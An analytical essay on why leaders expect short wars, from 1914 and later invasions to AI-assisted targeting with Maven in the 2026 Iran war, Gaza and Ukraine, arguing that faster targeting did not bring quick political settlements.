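*The short-war illusion* (Farrar 1972) popularised the idea that German leaders stumbled into a long war because they expected a short one. Van Evera extended this to Europe as a whole, arguing that a "cult of the offensive" had kept people from seeing how much machine guns, barbed wire and railways strengthened defenders. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a "brief storm". The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and a Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

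Other historians think the planners were not counting on a short war. Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (roughly, "The German General Staff and the illusion of the short war"), called the illusion a myth. He and Herwig (2002), in *Germany and the short-war illusion*, both conclude that German commanders feared a long war and risked it anyway. Förster thinks they did so partly to protect their high position in German society, which depended on their claim to be able to win wars. Herwig sees in this "a much darker side to Berlin's decision for war".

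Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, looks beyond Germany and finds no consensus among the leaders of any major power that the war would be short. Britain, for example, immediately began raising armies that could not fight until well into 1915. Joffre meant his first attacks to pin down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not expect them to decide the war. Even the saying that the war would be over by Christmas began as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

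Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, also argues that German leaders understood the risks when they went to war and had no bold plan for quick victory.

The evidence about Moltke supports the revisionists. He made his invasion harder to keep Dutch trade open, which would have been pointless if he had been sure of winning in forty days. He also tried to stockpile supplies for a long war, but the Prussian War Ministry blocked him. The ministry did so because it assumed that modern economies were too fragile for a long struggle and that whichever side lost the first battles would therefore give up.

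Some powerful Germans therefore did believe in a short war, and they controlled the supplies. The envoy's report is better evidence of what officers believed than the Kaiser's promise, which he made to encourage his troops. The revisionists have shown that not everyone shared the illusion, but they have not shown that it had no influence on German policy.

A leader may also gamble on a quick victory he thinks unlikely if he expects the odds to be worse later. Suppose German leaders valued a quick victory at 1, peace at 0 and a long war at −1. If they put the chance of a quick victory at 30% in 1914 but only 5% in 1917, they would value war in 1914 at −0.4 and war in 1917 at −0.9. They would prefer peace to either war, but they would rather attack in 1914 than wait if they thought the chance of war in 1917 was above 44%. Moltke said in December 1912 that he thought war was unavoidable, and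 "the sooner the better".

These two readings lead to different advice about AI. If leaders went to war in 1914 because they misunderstood modern weapons, armies could help prevent a similar mistake by testing AI honestly, including in exercises where the enemy has good AI too. Advisers could also repeat O'Hanlon's warning that a partial lead will not make victory quick.

If they were gambling, they would learn nothing new from the warning. AI speed would then appeal most to a country that thinks war is coming anyway and expects to lose a long one, perhaps because its rival can build more ships and drones. Such a country needs reasons to believe it can safely stay at peace, and a better forecast of the war will not provide them.

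Leaders may also convince themselves that a war will go well because they need to believe it. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examined significant uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them. Lebow thinks leaders usually had access to information that would have corrected them, but ignored it because they wanted to believe that force would work. Some of these cases may have been reasonable gambles that look like miscalculations only because they failed. But if Lebow is right, exercises and forecasts will help only when someone can make leaders take bad news seriously.

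### Plans modelled on earlier victories

Four later invasions also began with hopes of quick success.

| Invasion | What the attackers expected | What they relied on | How long the war lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany into the Soviet Union, 1941 | Victory within about four months | Tanks, motorised troops and aircraft working together | Nearly four years |
| Iraq into Iran, 1980 | Victory within weeks | Surprise air strikes on airfields, then a tank advance | Nearly eight years |
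| United States and allies into Iraq, 2003 | A short campaign and an early withdrawal | Precision weapons and a small, fast ground force | Nearly nine years |
| Russia into Ukraine, 2022 | The fall of Kyiv within days | Surprise, airborne troops, missiles and agents inside Ukraine | More than three years |

Germany invaded the Soviet Union after defeating France in 1940. According to Ehlert and colleagues, the success in France left Hitler and his generals with the "delusion of the worldwide blitzkrieg". But the Soviet Union had room to retreat and kept raising new armies. In August 1941 Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Supplies fell behind the tanks, and many soldiers faced the winter without warm clothing.

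Saddam Hussein's air force tried to repeat Israel's success of 1967 by destroying Iranian aircraft on the ground. But Iran had also learned from that war and kept many of its aircraft in hardened shelters. These aircraft bombed Iraq the next day. Saddam also hoped that the Arabs of Khuzestan, the oil-rich province he invaded, would welcome his troops, but few did. The attack helped Iran's new revolutionary government unite the country behind it.

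American planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the quick victories of 1991 in Kuwait and 2001 in Afghanistan in mind, and one prominent supporter of the war predicted a "cakewalk". The advance on Baghdad was as quick as they expected, and the Pentagon hoped to be down to about 30,000 troops by the autumn. But the occupation authorities disbanded the Iraqi army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers unemployed, and an insurgency grew.

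O'Hanlon suggests that Vladimir Putin expected Ukraine to fall almost as easily as Crimea had in 2014. On the first day of the invasion, Russian helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, so that transport planes could bring in more. Ukrainian artillery and counterattacks kept the planes from landing. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the capital, and within six weeks the Russians had withdrawn from the area around it.

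These cases support O'Hanlon's point about theories of quick victory better than his point about new technology. Iraq's jets and tanks were ordinary weapons for 1980, and Russia counted mainly on surprise and weak resistance. All four attackers trusted a method that had recently worked against someone else. The same was true in 1914, because Prussia had used railways to great effect against France in 1870. AI may therefore tempt leaders most after it has helped someone win quickly against a weak or unprepared enemy.

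### When quick victory came

In 1866, faster weapons helped Prussia win a short war against Austria. Prussian soldiers had the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that they could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders. Prussia also had five railway lines to carry its army to the frontier, while Austria had only one. At Königgrätz, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, many of them as prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

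The Prussian king and his generals wanted to go on to Vienna. The prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded the king to accept a peace that took no Austrian land for Prussia. Without Bismarck, the war might have lasted longer, even with the same rifles and railways. Prussia's technical lead also disappeared quickly, and by 1870 the French had a better rifle.

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although France and its allies had more tanks. German tanks had radios, and commanders near the front could change their plans within hours. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, worked in a headquarters without a radio, and his orders often arrived after the situation had changed.

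Germany's defeat of France in 1940 may be the best historical example of an army winning because it made decisions faster than its enemy. But the victory did not end the war, because Britain fought on. Many German generals had not expected it and had feared a repeat of 1914.

Many forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War were too pessimistic. Some American analysts expected thousands of American deaths, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. The coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces, bombed Iraqi troops and infrastructure for over five weeks, and then drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting.

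Stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and guided bombs helped the coalition win the 1991 Gulf War, although less than a tenth of the weapons dropped were guided. The coalition also had a limited aim and fought in open desert against an enemy with no ally willing to fight for it. The war settled who would rule Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the United States went to war with him again in 2003.

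Azerbaijan won two quick victories over Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. After fighting in 2016 brought only small gains, it kept using its oil money to buy Turkish and Israeli drones. In 2020 it took 44 days to recover much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

Azerbaijan then blockaded what remained of the Armenian enclave for nine months and attacked on 19 September 2023. The local authorities surrendered in about a day, and neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers fought for them. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the entire population, fled. In August 2025, Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement.

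Azerbaijan's victory comes closest of these to being decisive politically as well as militarily, but a whole community lost its home because of the one-day attack in 2023.

Quick victories seem to differ from the failures more in how limited their political aims were than in technology. Prussia, the Gulf coalition and Azerbaijan wanted much less than the defeat of an entire country, while Germany in 1941, the United States in 2003 and Russia in 2022 wanted to destroy or replace a government. But Germany won quickly in 1940 despite having large aims, and Iraq's smaller aims in 1980 did not bring it a quick victory. A handful of famous wars is not enough evidence to establish the pattern.

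### How long wars usually last

Most wars between states are fairly short. Powell cites figures from Bennett and Stam for 78 such wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average. Thirteen of the wars (17%) lasted three years or more, and six of those lasted at least five.

At an average of fifteen months each, the 78 wars add up to about 98 years of fighting. The thirteen long wars account for at least 51 of those years, since seven lasted at least three years and six at least five. The other 65 therefore averaged less than nine months. A leader who expects a war to end within a year or so is making a reasonable guess, but the few long wars account for more than half of the time spent fighting, and Powell adds that they are among the most destructive.

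Wars since 1985 have varied just as widely in length. Russia defeated Georgia in five days in 2008, while Ethiopia and Eritrea fought for two years from 1998, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a much longer war. A long war also becomes more likely if an invasion turns into a civil war, as it did in Iraq. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

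A short war can still fail to achieve the attacker's goals. Lebow found in earlier research that states that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. If nearly all the states that achieved their goals also won militarily, about half of the military winners did not achieve theirs.

### Wars that nobody fought

People remember the quick wars that turned into disasters better than those that went to plan. Few lists of military lessons include the war between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, which lasted about four days. But even a complete list of wars would leave out the crises in which leaders expected a long war and decided not to fight. Suppose there were 100 crises in which leaders considered war:

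| What leaders expected | Crises | Wars | Crises settled without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick victory | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| A long war | 60 | 3 | 57 |

Suppose leaders expected a quick victory in 40 of 100 crises, and 20 of those led to war, along with three of the other 60. The expectation matters a lot in this example, because half of the crises with it led to war and only 5% of the others did. Now suppose leaders expected a quick victory in 87 of the 100 crises, and 20 of those led to war, along with three of the other 13. Then the expectation makes no difference, since about 23% of both kinds of crisis led to war. In both examples, leaders expected a quick victory in 20 of the 23 wars, or 87%, so historians can't tell the examples apart by studying only the wars. They also need to know what leaders expected in the crises that ended peacefully.

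Selection can also make leaders look more foolish than they were. Suppose three governments are each considering a war that would last 12 months, and their forecasts are 4, 12 and 36 months. If a government attacks only when it expects to win within six months, only the one with the 4-month forecast will attack, and its war will last three times as long as its leaders expected. Historians who studied that war would find a short-war illusion, although the forecasts as a group were not biased towards short wars.

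If the forecasts had been 8, 12 and 18 months, nobody would have attacked. New technology probably makes forecasts vary more because nobody has used it in a war. That wider spread could produce the pattern O'Hanlon describes even if planners were no more optimistic than usual. So AI might make wars more likely just by making their length harder to predict.

Past wars therefore show that leaders have often expected quick victories and been badly wrong, and how particular plans failed. But historians cannot use these cases to estimate the chance that a plan based on AI would fail, or how many wars the hope of quick victory has caused. Lebow acknowledges a related limit of his book, which covers only miscalculations that led to the use of force. Miscalculation can also keep the peace, when leaders overestimate an enemy and hold back.

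In the autumn of 1939, Hitler wanted to attack France at once, but many of his generals objected because the existing plan seemed likely to end in another stalemate. Early in 1940 they adopted a new plan to send the tanks through the Ardennes, and Halder, one of the doubters, came to support it. The two armies had not changed much in those months, so the prospect of a quick victory probably did much to win him over. But Germany was already at war with France, and Hitler had been willing to attack despite his generals' doubts. Bad weather was the main reason for the delay.

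## AI-speed targeting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

Several armies have now used AI-assisted targeting in war, so recent wars give more direct evidence on whether AI can bring quick victory than earlier wars fought with railways and tanks. The largest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but more than nine months later the two sides still had no settlement.

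### What Maven did

American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a digital map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes, this one program covers the whole kill chain. Software marks a possible target, and a user selects it. The user compares nearby aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches its effects on surveillance video.

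Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Maven's algorithms identify potential targets, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven also helped choose the weapons.

All of this is decision support, with people approving the strikes. The war is therefore evidence about fast planning with ordinary aircraft and missiles, not about the "hyperwar" that Allen and Husain imagined.

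### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, opened at more than double the pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Counts for the whole campaign differ slightly. The Washington Institute reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, while Boot (2026), in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, gives 13,000 for American and Israeli forces together in the first month.

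If the Washington Institute's figures are right, the pace fell to about 320 targets a day after the first day. By then the limit was probably aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting, rather than slow software. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that puts the system's more recent capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate it could have produced the entire campaign's targets in less than three days, so even faster targeting would have added little.

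The defence analyst John Arquilla thinks the pace was already too high for careful human review. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which leaves just under three minutes for each if they are reviewed one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour per target, and planners had probably studied some of the sites for years. But Arquilla also describes an Air Force goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would give ten teams only 36 seconds per target.

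### What the bombing achieved

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the opening attacks killed many senior officials and commanders. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that, about a month into the war, American sources told Reuters a third of Iran's missile arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Iran had begun with 2,500 to 6,000 ballistic missiles. If those proportions apply to the missiles alone, it still had roughly 800 to 2,000 that the bombing had not touched.

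Iran also kept launching Shahed drones, which are small, easy to hide and quick to fire. Boot puts the price of a common version at about $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs $3.4 million. Iranian drones and missiles damaged or destroyed American aircraft on the ground and several air-defence radars. Iran could hit these targets despite its slower kill chain because their locations were known.

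The political results were much worse for the attackers. Boot notes that the campaign neither toppled the government nor secured Iran's stock of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Khamenei's son took over as leader. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, causing a global energy crisis. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that Donald Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. This conclusion understates the missile campaign, which did a great deal of damage, but it is fair about the settlement.

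### Nine months without a settlement

American leaders announced success several times. On 20 March, three weeks into the war, Trump said the United States was "getting very close to meeting our objectives" and was considering winding down the war, according to Axios' *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (2026). In May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, declared Operation Epic Fury "concluded" and its objectives achieved, while the Strait of Hormuz remained virtually shut, according to KSL's *Trump pauses effort to escort ships in Strait of Hormuz*.

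In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but by the end of the month they were exchanging strikes again over attacks on shipping.

In July the United States bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper then advised stopping because the strikes had reached the limit of their effectiveness and his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Cooper was talking about the two-week campaign, and he added that 20% of the targets designated for Epic Fury remained, although some later accounts imply that the United States had run out of targets in all of Iran.

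If the 13,000 targets already struck were 80% of the total, about 3,000 were left. At the campaign's average pace, American forces could have struck them in less than ten days, so they did not lack speed. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. Axios reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned of a shortage of interceptors, and that Trump's advisers recognised limits to what bombing could accomplish.

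That pause also ended, and by 2 September the two sides had resumed their attacks, although Trump's aides wanted to keep the war from escalating before the November elections, according to *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026).

On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. Trump argued that he did not need new strikes or a deal. As of 7 December, talks remained stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

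Fast targeting gave the United States little help with the Strait of Hormuz. Iran can keep tankers away, even if U.S. forces find and strike targets faster, by making shipowners and insurers fear that a few drones, missiles or mines will get through.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 170. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so accounts of the cause depend largely on leaks.

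Most explanations of the Minab school strike begin with old data. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the military's record of the site was out of date. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but a reviewer who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the record.

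Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Planners also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An unreleased Pentagon review, described in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), reportedly attributed the strike partly to cuts to civilian-harm prevention staff and reliance on Palantir's system.

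Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

These accounts can be reconciled, because software can work exactly as its designers intended while processing a false record. The record would have been just as wrong in a slow campaign, but officials under less pressure to produce targets might have heeded the warnings.

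Speed also affects how soon an army can learn from a mistake. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". On 11 March the press reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, probably because of an error on the target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the campaign's average pace, American forces would have struck about 4,500 targets by then, more than a third of the eventual total, including any others listed because of outdated records.

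Supporters argue that AI makes bombing less deadly to civilians by distinguishing targets better, according to IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. But even if each strike is more accurate, a faster campaign could make more mistakes overall because it includes more strikes. Suppose a slow campaign of 5,000 strikes hits the wrong building twice in every thousand, and a fast campaign of 13,000 strikes does so once in every thousand. The fast campaign has half the error rate, but it hits 13 wrong buildings while the slow one hits 10. Nobody has published the real error rates. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but those figures predate the war by two years. They also measure how well software recognises objects in images, which was not the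 problem in Minab.

### Why victory in the air did not end the war

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had surprised them. His point is that targeting systems maximise the number of useful strikes but don't assess whether more strikes will produce the desired political result.

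Boot agrees that the trouble was turning tactical success into strategic results, and adds that the United States had the same trouble in Afghanistan and Iraq. He emphasises supplies more than Feldstein does. The US Army fired its entire stock of one new precision missile, and American forces began the war with no cheap defence against drones. His account implies that better-supplied forces would have done better, though he does not claim that more missiles would have brought down the government.

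Arquilla blames strategic air power itself, which he thinks failed again, with or without AI. If he is right, the war is mainly a test of bombing, and AI made a limited method faster. Bombing has sometimes helped force a concession. Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 after 11 weeks of bombing, but it had also lost Russia's support and faced a possible invasion, whereas no army was advancing on Tehran.

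Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, writing for the Washington Institute, is more favourable to the technology. She thinks the war demonstrated a real operational advantage, and she wants analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendation. Such analysts would help to prevent another Minab, but they would not have reopened the strait.

The campaign does have a good defence. Cooper was responsible for military objectives, and he can point to wrecked missile forces and to aircrews who received threat warnings within seconds. Destroying launchers sooner also prevents attacks. Suppose Iran has 100 launchers that each fire one missile a day. If the attacker destroys them at a steady rate over 20 days, they fire about 1,000 missiles, compared with about 250 if it takes five days. Speed could have saved many lives in Israel, the Gulf states and American bases, even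 though it did not end the war. IBTimes Australia reports one sequence in which Maven helped planners choose strikes that weakened Iran's early retaliation.

The remaining obstacle looks a lot like a commitment problem. ABC News reported that on 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Americans had betrayed every negotiation midway, "either by starting a war or by violating agreements", and added, "There is no trust". He has an interest in blaming the other side, but the United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice in nine months, so its government has reason to doubt any promise of peace, however many launchers it has lost.

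American and Israeli officials called the war preemptive, but many of their reasons, such as the danger of a future nuclear weapon, fit a preventive war better. Weisiger's research suggests that preventive wars are unusually hard to settle when the first attack fails to defeat the enemy. That would explain the stalemate even if AI had no effect on it.

The war is therefore strong evidence that fast targeting is not enough to bring a quick settlement, but weak evidence on whether it shortens wars, since nobody can observe the same war fought with slower software. That slower war might have lasted just as long and killed more people, or the attackers might have accepted narrower aims at the start.

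### Whether AI made the war more likely

Pete Hegseth issued his "AI-first" strategy seven weeks before the attack, and O'Connor writes that the administration went to war with unprecedented faith in automated systems. Feldstein's remark that leaders were surprised also suggests they had expected speed to bring victory. But O'Connor and Feldstein took no part in the decision and made these judgements months later. Trump's optimism on 20 March is better evidence that he expected a short war, but he expressed it after the fighting had begun and did not attribute it to AI.

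The main reasons officials gave for attacking Iran were its nuclear programme, missiles, support for armed groups abroad and violent suppression of protests. AI was not among them, and the United States had launched large air campaigns long before Maven existed, so it could plausibly have made the same decision without AI.

AI could still have contributed indirectly. If planners promised more damage in the first days at less risk to American crews, war would have looked less harmful to the United States, narrowing the range of settlements both sides preferred to fighting. Trump may also have had in mind two recent successes: the short war with Iran in June 2025 and the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Earlier attackers often wrongly expected a method that had just worked elsewhere to work again. To show that AI speed mattered here, historians would need records of advisers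 forecasting a shorter war or fewer losses because of it, and no such record is public.

By O'Connor's account, public support for the war fell steeply despite low American losses, and both Trump and the vice-president, JD Vance, acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in November. Konaev had argued that leaders who lose few soldiers come under less pressure to stop. Trump did come under pressure, but it mostly led to a quieter war rather than to the concessions that might have ended it.

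The war may also affect the chance of another. In March, three weeks into the bombing, a Pentagon memo set out plans to give Maven permanent funding as a "program of record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report that a presidential memorandum in June required the armed forces to deploy new models within a month of release but named no office responsible for their reliability. They add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Officials who remember the first 24 hours better than the following nine months could be overconfident in another crisis.

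### Gaza and the supply of targets

Israel used AI to choose targets in Gaza before the United States did so in Iran. Its Gospel system recommends sites to bomb, and its Lavender system produces lists of suspected militants. Georgia Tech's article describes both as decision-support systems, like Maven. The Gaza war began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and lasted two years, with one long truce, until a ceasefire in October 2025, and Hamas had still not disarmed.

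The war in Gaza suggests that faster targeting can prolong a war by using software to keep adding targets. Running out of targets used to give commanders a reason to stop, as it did Cooper around the Strait of Hormuz. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its AI-assisted targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day in the brief war of 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. An air force that strikes 100 targets a day would use up a year of the old output in half a day.

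Other causes probably mattered more. Hamas held hostages and fought from tunnels, and Israel wanted to destroy it completely. Even with the same software, a less ambitious aim might have allowed an earlier ceasefire.

Arquilla links the AI recommendations to the deaths of tens of thousands of innocent people in Gaza, and thinks officers tended to defer to the machine, a large-scale case of automation bias. Human policy also contributed. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that early in the war their commanders had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant on Lavender's lists. The military disputed the magazine's account. If the officers were right, commanders set the limit and the software let the air force apply it thousands of times.

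### Ukraine, where both sides are fast

In Iran and Gaza, only one side had advanced AI targeting. In Ukraine, both sides have drones, constant surveillance and software to help use them, so when one side makes a gain, the other often makes a similar one. Neither has used speed to win quickly. In 2025, after three years of fighting, Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory.

In Ukraine, drones watch a wide strip on both sides of the front and attack almost anything that moves in it. An army that gathers tanks for a breakthrough is likely to lose them on the way, so soldiers often advance on foot in groups of two or three. Such small groups can take a treeline, but they can hardly exploit a gap before the defender closes it.

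AI is used more narrowly in these drones than in Maven. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones use AI to find the target themselves. This works less well than its reputation suggests, according to Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Better software will probably find more of them, and the other side will change its camouflage in response.

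Quantity matters at least as much as speed. Boot reports that Ukraine planned to build seven million drones in 2026. That is about 19,000 a day, more than the 16,000 that the entire US military fielded that year. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones that cost as little as $1,000, and the new defences have helped it shoot down more than 90% of the Shaheds that Russia fires. During the Iran war, the Gulf states signed agreements to get this expertise.

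For Ukraine, a long war was better than the quick one Russia had planned. Advocates who promise short wars usually assume the right side will win them. If drones and fast targeting helped Ukraine avoid defeat in weeks, they made the war longer and far deadlier, but they also preserved the country's independence, which a count of days and deaths doesn't measure.

### Two quick operations

Two recent operations fit the case for speed better. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. The United States joined after nine days, and a ceasefire stopped the fighting on the twelfth day. There is little evidence that AI played a role. According to O'Connor, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI was an instrument of aggression in both this war and the one that began in 2026. He was making a case against an enemy, but the claim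 is plausible because Israel had used AI targeting for years.

In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that took a few hours. The military used Claude with Maven to support the operation, according to Georgia Tech's article, which is based on press reports. Nobody has shown how much the two systems contributed. Special forces, good intelligence and control of the air could have produced the same result without a language model.

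| Conflict | Evidence that AI helped with targeting | Attacker's main aim | Length and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Strong, for both sides | Control of Ukraine | Years of slow-moving lines |
| Gaza, 2023–2025 | Strong, for Israel | Destroy Hamas and free the hostages | Two years until a ceasefire |
| Iran, June 2025 | Thin | Damage nuclear and missile programmes | 12 days, then a new war eight months later |
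| Venezuela, January 2026 | Some, for the United States | Seize the president | Hours, with his deputy taking over |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Strong, for the United States | End the nuclear and missile threat | 38 days of heavy bombing, then no settlement by December |

The two quick operations had the narrowest aims and the weakest evidence about AI. This matches the older pattern in which limited aims mattered more than new weapons. The raid in Venezuela succeeded because it aimed to remove one man, whose government could carry on without him. Killing Iran's leader in 2026 did not settle the dispute, because it was with the state he led.

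The June 2025 war also shows how easily a short war can make the winner look more successful than it was. The fighting lasted 12 days, but the same dispute led to a larger war the following February, so it may make more sense to treat the two as one conflict with a long pause.

### No test against an equal

Five conflicts are too few to separate the effect of AI from everything else that differed between them. In four of them, the side with the better AI also had far better aircraft, intelligence and finances, so it would probably have won the early battles anyway. The war in Ukraine is more even, but neither side controls the air or has an American-style network linking every sensor to every weapon.

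To measure what AI speed added in Iran, researchers would need secret data on how many of the 13,000 targets came from software, how long each took from detection to strike, how many had moved or been misidentified, and how similar strikes went without AI. The Pentagon has published totals, which mostly measure effort. Palantir and Iran both have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, though they would exaggerate different aspects of it.

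No war has yet pitted two great powers with advanced military AI against each other. In such a war, each side would attack the satellites, data links and command posts that its opponent's software depends on. Iran could do this only on a small scale. Even against Iran, American forces sometimes misidentified their own. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command, in a preliminary assessment, called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The investigation is continuing, and nothing so far links the error to AI, but jamming and deception by an equal opponent would make such errors more likely.

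Faster targeting would also use up munitions faster. Boot cites warnings that the United States could exhaust key munitions within a week of war with China. Even if software chose targets superbly during that week, both governments could end it with damaged networks, few missiles and their dispute unresolved.
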